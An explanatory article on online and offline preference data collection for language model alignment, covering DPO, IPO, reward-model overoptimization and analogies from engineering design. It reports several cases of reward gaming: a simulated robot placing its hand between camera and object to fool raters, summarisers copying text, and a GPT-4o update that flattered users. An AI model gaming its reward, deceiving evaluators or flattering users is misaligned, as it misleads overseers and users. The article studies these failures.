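# Online and offline preference data collection in language model alignment

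## Preference labels, reward models and the ways of collecting data

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt somebody judged to be better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these records to adjust a model that is fluent after its first training on large amounts of text but often unhelpful or misleading. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the judgements, and the language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In offline training, the developer collects the preference data once and works from that fixed set. Online methods collect more data while the language model is changing, but papers differ on whether this means new responses, new judgements or both.

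When training runs long enough, the reward model's score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Collecting new preference labels on the language model's current responses, rather than those it produced at the start, might correct the scoring. Whether it does depends on why the scoring failed, so it helps to know how preference labels become scores.

### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL replied with only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, but that political positions can change and it is good to check a recent source. The person comparing the two chose GPT-4's reply.

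That choice is a preference label. The dataset stores it as a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (w for winner) and a rejected response $y_l$, without the rater's reason. GPT-4's reply names the right man, but it is also longer and more cautious, and the label would be the same whichever of these influenced the rater.

The label source can be a paid rater, a user of the product or another AI model. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes the forms that raters fill in. On many of them, raters mark how much better one response is on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale without a tie option but, like other projects, it used only the binary choice for training. Lambert also warns against reading "chosen" as "correct", because both responses may be wrong and the label then marks the less bad one.

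To get from labels to scores, most work uses a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score $r(x,y)$ and turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response to the second:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If GPT-4's reply scores 1 point more than its rival, the predicted probability that a rater picks it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same result as scores of 101 and 100. Liu and colleagues point out that the absolute level therefore can't be determined from any number of comparisons.

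The formula treats raters as interchangeable, but they are not. Liu and colleagues describe one way to correct this, which is to multiply the score difference by a reliability number for each rater. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 has a 62% chance of picking a response that scores 1 point higher than the other, compared with 73% under the original formula.

Nobody knows the true scores, so a reward model has to estimate them. It is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which comes to minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

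$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, the pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If it scores the loser 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the model strongly to correct mistaken orderings, but only for pairs in the dataset. In the South African case, a reward model could reduce its loss by rewarding correct names, length, or caveats.

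### Training the policy on the scores

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are responses, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. In each round of training, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes the high-scoring responses more probable while limiting how much the policy changes in each update.

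Left to maximise the score alone, the policy can wander far from where it began. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy's starting point. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the policy writes. The divergence is then zero at the start of training and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have given. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for responses similar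 to those it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy close to them. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 1 point higher, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds in its favor are e² to 1, about 7.4 to 1, and it gets 88% of their combined probability. With $\beta = 2$ it gets 62%.

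Rafailov and colleagues saw that the same relation can run backwards. If each set of scores has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some set of scores, and those scores are $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so the extra term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself, which is the method they called direct preference optimization (DPO):

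$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

If DPO training with $\beta = 0.5$ has moved a policy's odds between two responses from 1:1 to 7.4:1, the first response has an implied reward 1 point higher than the second. This predicts that raters will choose the first response 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31 if the rater did choose it. DPO needs no separate reward model. The policy also doesn't have to generate responses during training, so DPO takes little compute and is well suited to a fixed dataset.

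The recipe from Rafailov and colleagues begins by sampling pairs of responses from the reference model and having people label them. Rafailov and colleagues add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. If its responses came from another model that is no longer available, they first train the reference model on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between the data and the model that will learn from it.

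DPO's KL penalty can stop working when all the labels for a pair agree. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider two responses of which raters always prefer the first. No finite difference in scores gives a preference probability of exactly 1, so DPO keeps widening the gap until the second response has probability zero, whatever the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty. This can happen in practice because a dataset may hold only one or a few labels for a pair. If 80% of raters would prefer the first response, a handful of labels can easily all favor it, and DPO then treats the preference as certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this because a reward model in practice underfits and never reaches the infinite scores needed to fit such data.

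Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO. In the two-response case, if both responses start out equally likely and $\tau = 0.5$, IPO raises the preferred response's probability to 73%, while DPO raises it to 100%. With $\tau = 5$, IPO stops at about 52%. The fixed target also means that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still give the losing response the higher probability if the reference model favours that response strongly enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves.

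Neither method can learn about responses that the dataset leaves out. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and data that compare only the first two. Their loss then has infinitely many minimising policies, which differ in how much probability they give the third response. This is the simplest case of poor coverage, where a dataset fails to represent the responses that a policy is likely to produce.

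### Overoptimization and the gold reward

A reward model only approximates its label source, and a policy trained hard against it will end up producing outputs on which the two disagree. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality falls. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy still gets high scores from the reward model on new prompts, but those scores are no longer a reliable measure of quality.

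Plotting this directly would require a huge number of human judgements, with new ones at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. They treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the truth. A starting policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained the policy against one of the smaller models, without giving it access to the gold score, and recorded both scores.

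Early in training, both scores rise together. Then the gold reward flattens, peaks and falls, while the smaller model's score keeps climbing. The same pattern appeared with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples n responses from it and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. PPO needed a much larger KL distance to produce the same effects. A developer who tracked only the score used for training would see steady improvement even while the gold reward fell.

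Larger reward models gave higher gold scores, which declined later and more gradually. More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons did much better. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance.

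Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most runs. When they varied it, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty had much the same effect as ending the run early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, the penalty can limit the damage from a faulty reward model but does not correct the reward model itself.

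Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the policy leaving the region in which the reward model learned. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model can learn that longer is better, and it will keep giving longer answers higher scores after they have grown too long to be useful. Random noise in the smaller model's scores would not be enough to make the gold reward fall rather than level off. In their analysis, if the learned score equals the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, some of the optimisation is wasted on selecting for noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the learned score but never drops.

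The method has limits, most of which are stated in the paper. The gold model's labels are more consistent than those any group of human raters could supply. The gold model and the smaller models also use the same architecture, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have.

### Three choices behind the word "online"

If response quality falls because the policy now produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, collecting new labels on its current responses seems the natural fix. Authors often call this online training, but they also use the term for procedures that collect no new labels. These procedures involve three separate choices: where the responses that the policy trains on come from, who or what judges them, and whether the reward model is retrained as the policy changes.

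In standard RLHF with PPO, the label source is used only once, to label responses from the starting model. The reward model is trained on those labels and then frozen. During policy training, the current policy generates thousands of new responses at every stage, and the frozen reward model scores them. The sampling is online because the responses come from the current policy, but the label source never labels them.

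| Procedure | Who writes the responses in policy training | What the label source judges | Is the reward model retrained? | Online sampling | Fresh labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or IPO on a fixed dataset | The starting model or other models | Those responses, once, in advance | There is none | No | No |
| PPO with a frozen reward model | The current policy | The starting model's responses, once, in advance | No | Yes | No |
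| DPO with a live judge | The current policy | The current policy's responses | There is none | Yes | Yes |
| Iterated RLHF | The current policy | A new batch of its responses in each round | Yes, each round | Yes | Yes |

The literature classifies the second row as both online and offline. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts training as online if the policy's responses can get immediate feedback from the true source of preferences or from an approximation to it. A frozen reward model is such an approximation, so PPO qualifies. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) defines the online ideal as a process in which people respond to everything the model writes. Because that usually costs too much, it describes practical RLHF, which uses a dataset collected in advance, as an online problem that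 developers have converted into an offline one. The abstract of *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) bases the distinction on sampling from the current policy.

Other definitions of online and offline training vary the sampling, the labels and the retraining of the reward model all at once. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the offline learner receives a fixed log of labeled responses from the starting model. In each round, the online learner draws responses from the current policy, gets new labels from the true preferences and refits the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in their discussion of remedies, also use "online setup" to mean periodic human feedback and a new reward model. When online training beats offline training, the advantage could therefore come from the sampling, the labels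 or the retraining.

The related term "on-policy" also varies in meaning. Strictly, it describes data generated by the exact version of the policy that is about to be updated. Lambert writes that in preference work people use it more loosely, for data from the current family of models, such as a checkpoint from one training stage earlier. As training changes the policy, data that were on-policy at the time of rating become less representative of its outputs.

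Whether the live judge in the third row provides fresh labels depends on what it is. The survey by Gao, Song and colleagues notes that DPO can be made online with any evaluator able to compare new responses. If the evaluator is a person, or an AI model whose verdicts the developer treats as the standard, this is fresh labelling. If it is a reward model trained on earlier labels, the procedure belongs with frozen-reward PPO, because it adds no information about how the label source would judge the new responses.

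Iterated RLHF, in the last row, repeats the whole cycle. In each round, as Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe it in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the latest policy generates pairs of responses, the label source compares them, a reward model trains on the enlarged or renewed dataset, and the policy trains against that reward model. The new reward model's training data therefore includes kinds of responses that the old one's lacked. Wolf et al. also note that each round might fix overoptimization, might only postpone it, or might replace one exploitable flaw with another.

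Comparisons between the rows can be misleading because three rounds of relabelling usually produce more labels than one. In the simulation, more labels improved the gold reward even when the source of the responses stayed the same. An experiment can therefore show that fresher labels caused an improvement only if it keeps the number of labels equal.

### Reward-model error and label error

Two kinds of error can give a bad response a high score. Reward-model error is disagreement between the reward model and its label source, while label error is disagreement between the label source and what is actually good. Gao and colleagues make this distinction when they list what their simulation leaves out. In their set-up the gold model is right by definition, so label error is zero and all the overoptimization they measured comes from the reward model.

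The South African question can show both. Suppose the reward model has learned to predict the rater's choice from length and caveats. The policy trains against it and begins to produce long, careful replies that name the wrong president. The rater would reject these replies, so this is reward-model error. The original dataset may not reveal the error, because the starting model seldom wrote such replies, but fresh labels could. Once raters have compared long wrong answers with short right ones, the rule "longer is better" no longer fits the data, and retraining moves the reward model away from that rule.

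If the rater, too, believes Zuma is still in office, or trusts any reply that sounds careful, more labels from this rater will repeat the mistake. A retrained reward model will match the rater more closely, and the policy will move more confidently in the wrong direction. New labels can correct label error only if their source changes, for example if raters are better informed or have tools for checking the answer. When raters disagree because they want different things, it is also unclear what to measure the error against. Liu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether the target should be an average preference, the preference of some group, or one for each person.

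Outside simulations, the two errors are hard to tell apart because the same people often supply both the training labels and the test of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything a user told it, and withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert, who draws on the company's account, part of the reward came from a model of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that part outweighed the rest. Users who tried the update in side-by-side tests preferred it. Expert testers thought something felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery. If OpenAI had collected a larger and more recent batch of votes from the same users, they might well have favored the update again.

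## How repeated testing corrects a predictive model in engineering design

Engineers who design enzymes, drugs or machine parts usually can't test every candidate, because each test takes a laboratory experiment or a long computer simulation. Instead they fit a model, called a surrogate, to the measurements they already have and use it to search for the design with the highest predicted quality. The surrogate corresponds to the reward model in RLHF, and testing a proposed design corresponds to getting a fresh label on one of the current policy's responses.

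The search tends to pick designs whose predicted values are too high. Suppose a hundred designs are all worth 20, and the surrogate's errors are spread evenly between 5 too low and 5 too high. The highest prediction will be close to 25, but the design behind it will still be worth 20. The engineer gets less than predicted but has not ended up with a worse design. Similarly, in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's analysis, independent noise in a reward model slowed the gains without reversing them. Errors do more harm when they grow with distance from the measured designs, because an unrestricted search will move to where the predictions are too high. Even then, errors matter only if they change which design ranks first. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) argues that a surrogate that puts the designs in the right order leads to the best one even if all its predicted values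 are wrong.

When nobody can run new tests, researchers call the task offline model-based optimisation. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms "objective hacking" and "reward hacking" for exploiting a model's errors in regions without data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic* (2026) contrasts offline optimisation with online optimisation, where engineers keep running experiments to refine the model. Offline, the errors build up as the search moves away from the data. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that the best designs may lie where the dataset has few examples, so a search that stays close to the data can miss them.

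### A worked example

Suppose a design is a number x between 0 and 10, say the amount of an additive in a mixture, and its true quality is x(10 − x). Quality is zero at both ends and peaks at 25 when x = 5. An engineer who doesn't know this formula has measured quality at x = 1, 2 and 3 and found 9, 16 and 21.

A simple surrogate joins the measured points with straight segments and extends the last one. Quality rose by 5 between x = 2 and x = 3, so the surrogate adds 5 for each further unit of x and predicts 21 + 7 × 5 = 56 at x = 10. The engineer would have settled on that design if she were working offline, but she tests it and measures a quality of 0.

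She adds the result and refits the surrogate. It now falls from 21 at x = 3 to 0 at x = 10, so its highest point is at x = 3. One test has removed the false optimum and raised the quality of the proposed design from 0 to 21.

The search then stops, because the engineer has already measured x = 3 and testing it again would add nothing. At x = 5 the refitted surrogate predicts only 15, although the true quality is 25. Testing the designs with the highest predicted quality reveals which predictions are too high, but a design is never tested if its prediction is too low for it to be selected. To find x = 5, she has to test somewhere between 3 and 10 despite the low predictions there. A test at x = 6.5, for instance, would give 22.75 instead of the predicted 10.5, which would show her that this range was worth exploring.

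Now suppose she uses a least-squares straight line, the line with the smallest total squared error on the measurements. Fitted to the first three points, it also leads her to test x = 10, where the result is 0. The refitted line slopes downwards from 17.9 at x = 0, so she tests x = 0 and gets 0 again. With that result added, the line is still highest at x = 0, now at 11.4, so she would choose the design that has just failed. More tests can't fix this, because a sloping straight line is always highest at one end of the range, and both ends are worth 0.

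Curved models can get stuck in the same way. In *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, Jones (2001) searches for the lowest point of a function with two valleys by fitting a quadratic curve to eight measurements. The bottom of the fitted curve is near neither valley. Testing that point and refitting hardly changes the curve, so the search returns to almost the same place.

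### One round against five at the same cost

A fair comparison between testing in several rounds and testing in one round needs the same total number of tests for each, as with preference labels. Graff, Shakhnovich and Coley (2020) made this comparison in *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning*, using a library of 2.1 million molecules. Each test was a run of a docking program, which estimates how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, here the enzyme thymidylate kinase. They counted how many of the library's 1,000 best-scoring molecules each strategy found.

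Graff and colleagues began both strategies by scoring 8,400 random molecules and training a surrogate on the results. In the five-round version, they scored the 8,400 molecules with the best predictions, retrained the surrogate on everything scored so far, and repeated this until they had scored five such batches. In the single-round version, they picked all 42,000 molecules at once from the first surrogate's predictions. They therefore scored about 50,400 molecules with each strategy, or 2.4% of the library.

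| Random molecules first | Molecules chosen by the surrogate | Share of the top 1,000 found |
|---|---|---|
| 8,400 | Five batches of 8,400 | 97.7% |
| 8,400 | One batch of 42,000 | 94.9% |
| 42,000 | One batch of 8,400 | 77.4% |
| About 50,400 | None | 2.6% |

These figures are for the best surrogate, a neural network that works on the graph of a molecule's atoms and bonds. Five rounds missed 23 of the top 1,000 molecules and one round missed 51, a difference of under three percentage points. The advantage of repeated rounds was larger for two less flexible surrogates. Repeated rounds also saved tests. With half the budget, five rounds found 93.7% of the top molecules, nearly as many as one round found with the full budget.

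The third row shows that the way the tests were divided could matter more than the number of rounds. Its surrogate had five times as much initial training data as the one in the second row, but the strategy found far fewer of the best molecules because most of its tests were on randomly chosen molecules.

The benchmark was a fairly easy test of correction. The search could choose only from a fixed library, and the first random batch had sampled all parts of it, so the surrogate did not have to extrapolate as in the example from x = 3 to x = 10. Five rounds might have had a larger advantage over one if the starting data had come from a narrow group of molecules.

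Many studies that report improvement over several rounds don't hold the number of tests fixed. In *Closed-Loop Molecular Inverse Design with Semantic LLM Surrogates* (2026), going from 3 rounds to 11 improved the score on one drug-design task from 0.583 to 0.627. Each round generated 10 molecules, so the longer run produced 110 and the shorter one 30. The extra molecules might explain the gain just as well as the extra feedback does.

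Laboratory campaigns are even harder to interpret because people, as well as the model, learn between rounds. In *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion* (2023), researchers tested 374 antibody designs over three rounds and retrained their model after each. In the second round, the designs' expression (how well cells could produce them) dropped sharply. The researchers traced this mainly to setting a KL penalty too low, which let the model delete parts of the antibody's framework. In the third round, they tried larger penalties and kept the sequence length constant, and expression recovered. They credit the overall improvement to both the new data and lessons like this one. Testing clearly helped, but part of the correction came from people changing the search, and retraining on the results alone might not have been enough.

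### Four conditions for correction

In the example, the same test at x = 10 corrected one surrogate but left the other with a new bad proposal. Testing works only if it measures what the engineer wants and the surrogate can represent the results. The engineer also has to keep her old measurements and run some tests in the regions that matter.

Suppose her instrument is faulty and reads x(16 − x), overstating quality more as the amount of additive increases. Its highest reading is 64, at x = 8, where the true quality is 16. This label error would lead her to x = 8 even with a perfect surrogate and unlimited tests. The docking benchmark has a similar problem. Graff and colleagues presume that molecules with better docking scores are more likely to bind in a real experiment. They cite earlier work that found such a correlation but did not test binding themselves, so their 97.7% is a success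 rate at finding high scores.

Even an accurate laboratory test can be too narrow. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) worked to improve an enzyme that makes two forms of a product, only one of which they wanted. They scored each variant by its yield of the wanted form minus its yield of the other. After measuring 216 random variants, they ran two more rounds, using a surrogate model to choose 90 variants for each. The best variant from the first round had a total yield of 93% and a 12 to 1 ratio of the wanted form to the other. The second round raised these to 99% and 14 to 1. Yang and colleagues then tried the variants from the last round on eight closely related starting materials, some differing from the original by a single atom. A different variant performed best on each one. The team had found the best enzyme for the reaction they measured,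 though most of the other variants also did better than the original enzyme on the related reactions.

The same project shows why the surrogate's form matters. Before using machine learning, Yang and colleagues changed the enzyme at one position at a time and then combined the best changes. None of the combinations had both a high yield and a strong preference for the desired form, because the effect of a change at one position depended on what was at the others. A surrogate that only added up the effects of single changes would have the same limitation as the straight line. No set of test results could make it predict that changes that look poor on their own work well together, as they did in the winning variant. Yang and colleagues used a group of neural networks, which can represent these interactions. A reward model with too little capacity can likewise be unable to represent its raters'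 judgements, however many it is trained on.

Jones's remedy is a surrogate that passes exactly through every measurement, so a bad result always changes the prediction at the tested point. The surrogate becomes more accurate as more well-spread points are added. An exact fit suits the computer simulations that Jones mainly had in mind, because they return the same answer every time. If the tests are noisy, as laboratory measurements and human ratings are, the surrogate will also fit the noise.

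New results help only if the engineer keeps the old ones too. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) follows the usual practice of adding each round's measurements to the existing dataset and training the surrogate on all of them. Suppose the engineer in the example kept only her two latest measurements, 21 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 10. The line through them rises to the left and predicts 30 at x = 0. Her discarded results at x = 1 and x = 2 would have ruled this out. She tests x = 0 and gets 0. Her two latest results are now both 0, so the surrogate predicts 0 everywhere, even at x = 3, where she had measured 21.

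The remaining problem is the one that left her at x = 3. Jones gives an example where a search guided by a curve through every measurement quickly reaches the bottom of one valley and never finds the deeper one to its left. He draws on a 1987 theorem by Törn and Žilinskas, under which a method is guaranteed to find the best point of every continuous function only if its tests eventually come as close as you like to every point in the range. That would take far too many tests. Jones concludes that, in practice, a method needs some feature that sends it back from time to time to regions it has hardly explored.

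Some surrogates make this easier by estimating their own uncertainty. In kriging, a statistical method that Jones describes, the estimated error is zero at the measured points and rises with distance from them, so the search can give some weight to places where the estimated error is high. Yang and colleagues used Thompson sampling, which draws a surrogate at random from those plausible given the data and tests the design that it rates highest. Another safeguard is to choose designs that differ from each other. *Enhanced Sequence-Activity Mapping and Evolution of Artificial Metalloenzymes by Active Learning* reports a selection of 720 enzyme variants that had high predicted activity but were not all close relatives, in case the top predictions were wrong. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide which responses to send to raters.

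Reaching the right regions doesn't always take several rounds. If the engineer had spent her four tests on x = 2, 4, 6 and 8, she would have found a quality of 24 without refitting the surrogate. Her four tests at 1, 2, 3 and 10 led only to 21. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for proteins in *TALK*. Their method chooses a whole batch in advance, favouring variants whose measurements should most reduce the surrogate's uncertainty about the variants the engineer cares about. This is possible because, with the surrogate's settings fixed, the expected reduction in uncertainty depends on which variants she measures, not on the results. They argue that one large enough batch may make further rounds unnecessary.

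Spreading tests over the range of designs requires the engineer to specify in advance which designs she wants to predict. It also gets harder as designs become more complicated. Huang and colleagues calculate that a protein with 50 changeable positions has 950 variants with one change, few enough for a laboratory to measure them all, but about 134 million with three changes.

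## OpenAI's first comparisons, 2017 to 2020

OpenAI's work on fresh labelling began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing one of seven Atari games or controlling a simulated robot in one of eight tasks. They picked the better clip in each pair while the agent was training, so the reward model kept receiving labels on the agent's latest behaviour.

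### Early labels and the Pong agent

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them one at a time. In one version, they collected labels only at the beginning of training, when the agent was still acting at random. A program supplied the labels for these tests and always chose the clip that earned more true reward. On the robot tasks, the full method and the early-label version each had 700 labels. On the Atari games, the full method had 5,500 and the early-label version had 5,000. Christiano and colleagues present the scores as learning curves, without listing final figures, and describe the early-label version's performance as poor.

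Their example is Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball. When all the labels came from early in training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the same sequence of shots repeated endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A random player misses often and rarely scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few winning shots. Labelling had stopped by the time the agent could keep a rally going, so no new labels corrected the reward model's failure to reward winning points.

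This is strong evidence for fresh labels, because the label counts were nearly equal and the game's own reward measured the result. It is also an extreme case, because the agent started from random behaviour and no penalty kept it near that starting point. A language model starts out fluent, and a KL penalty usually keeps it close to that start, so early labels should stay useful for longer.

Even the full method collected more labels at the start than later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random agent, and the labelling rate fell as training went on. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight. Discarding older labels risks losing information about past mistakes, as happened when the engineer kept only her two latest measurements, but the experiments did not test the effect of this choice.

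When people labelled the Atari games, the agents often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer labels from a program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human error, disagreement between raters and the raters' uneven pace may explain this. A burst of labelling concentrates the labels on what the agent is doing at that moment, leaving few for what it does next.

Fresh labels did not prevent every failure. OpenAI's account of the project describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was grasping it. Further labels from the same camera angle would have repeated the mistake. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the raters.

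### Online and offline labels for text

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In two tasks, the model continued book excerpts, in a positive, happy style for one task and a vividly descriptive style for the other. In the other two, it summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles or Reddit posts, whose authors often add their own summary under the heading "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Raters hired through Scale AI saw four responses to each prompt and picked the best.

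For offline collection, the raters judged only responses from the original GPT-2, and the reward model trained once on those labels. For online collection, Ziegler and colleagues set a schedule for how many labels they wanted by the time the policy had trained on $n$ of its 2 million responses:

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before policy training and $N$ is the final total. Raters were due to supply 75% of the remaining $N - N_0$ labels by halfway through policy training, which paused if they fell behind. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during this training, each time starting from the original language model and using every label collected so far.

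They then compared the finished policies on 1,024 prompts per task, with three raters voting on each.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy won | Offline policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Fresh labels made no clear difference to the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that these tasks need very little data, which fits their finding that offline policies with 20,000 labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against those with 5,000. If a few thousand labels on the original model's text are enough to train a reward model to recognize cheerful writing, fresh labels can improve it only slightly.

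On summaries, the online policies won nearly two-thirds of the time, and the offline ones often made inaccurate statements. In its account of the work, OpenAI wrote that the offline strategy "performed poorly". Both used the same number of labels, so label count can't explain the difference, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%, while the results table gives 64%. Training runs also varied a lot. The online Reddit policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the one with 30,000, although extra labels should not make a policy worse. Ziegler and colleagues also used a fixed KL penalty weight in the summary tasks, and they note that runs with the same weight can end at quite different KL distances. Some of the gap could therefore exist because one policy moved further from the starting model than the other.

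### How the summariser learned to copy

The online policies had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters chose the policies' summaries over human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons. However, they preferred simply copying the first three sentences of the text to the trained policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

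Ziegler and colleagues explain how this could have happened. The instructions told raters that a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text, but did not tell them to mark down copying. When the researchers checked 30 of the original GPT-2's summaries from each dataset, only 6 were accurate. The model sometimes copied sentences from the text, and these were usually accurate. Raters who chose accurate summaries therefore often chose copied ones, so the reward model learned to score copying highly and the policy copied more.

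Part of this was a real improvement, since 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying policy were accurate after training. In another version, the policy first learned to imitate human summaries and then trained on the raters' preferences. This version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. Raters preferred the copying policy in 80% of Reddit comparisons and 74% of news comparisons, which was reasonable on accuracy alone.

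Accuracy alone did not seem to explain why raters also preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the researchers had wanted the model to learn. Raters could work faster by looking mainly for copying, because checking whether a sentence appears in the source is quicker than checking a paraphrase, which requires understanding both texts. On Reddit summaries, two authors picked the same response out of four 61% of the time. An author and a rater agreed 38% or 46% of the time (the paper gives both figures), compared with 25% expected by chance.

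This was an error in the labels, so new labels from the same raters could not correct it. Copying also narrowed the range of responses the raters saw. Once nearly every response from the current policy was a copy, comparing four of them mainly showed which sentences to copy. Some comparisons still included responses from the original GPT-2, but most of its summaries were inaccurate, so raters had little reason to prefer paraphrase.

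### The cost of continuous labelling

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the online set-up for part of the problem. Scale had to return labels quickly, so by the time it identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Scale checked raters by mixing in test questions whose answers its trusted raters had agreed on. These questions used responses from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, its responses no longer resembled those in the test questions, so raters could in principle tell which questions were tests.

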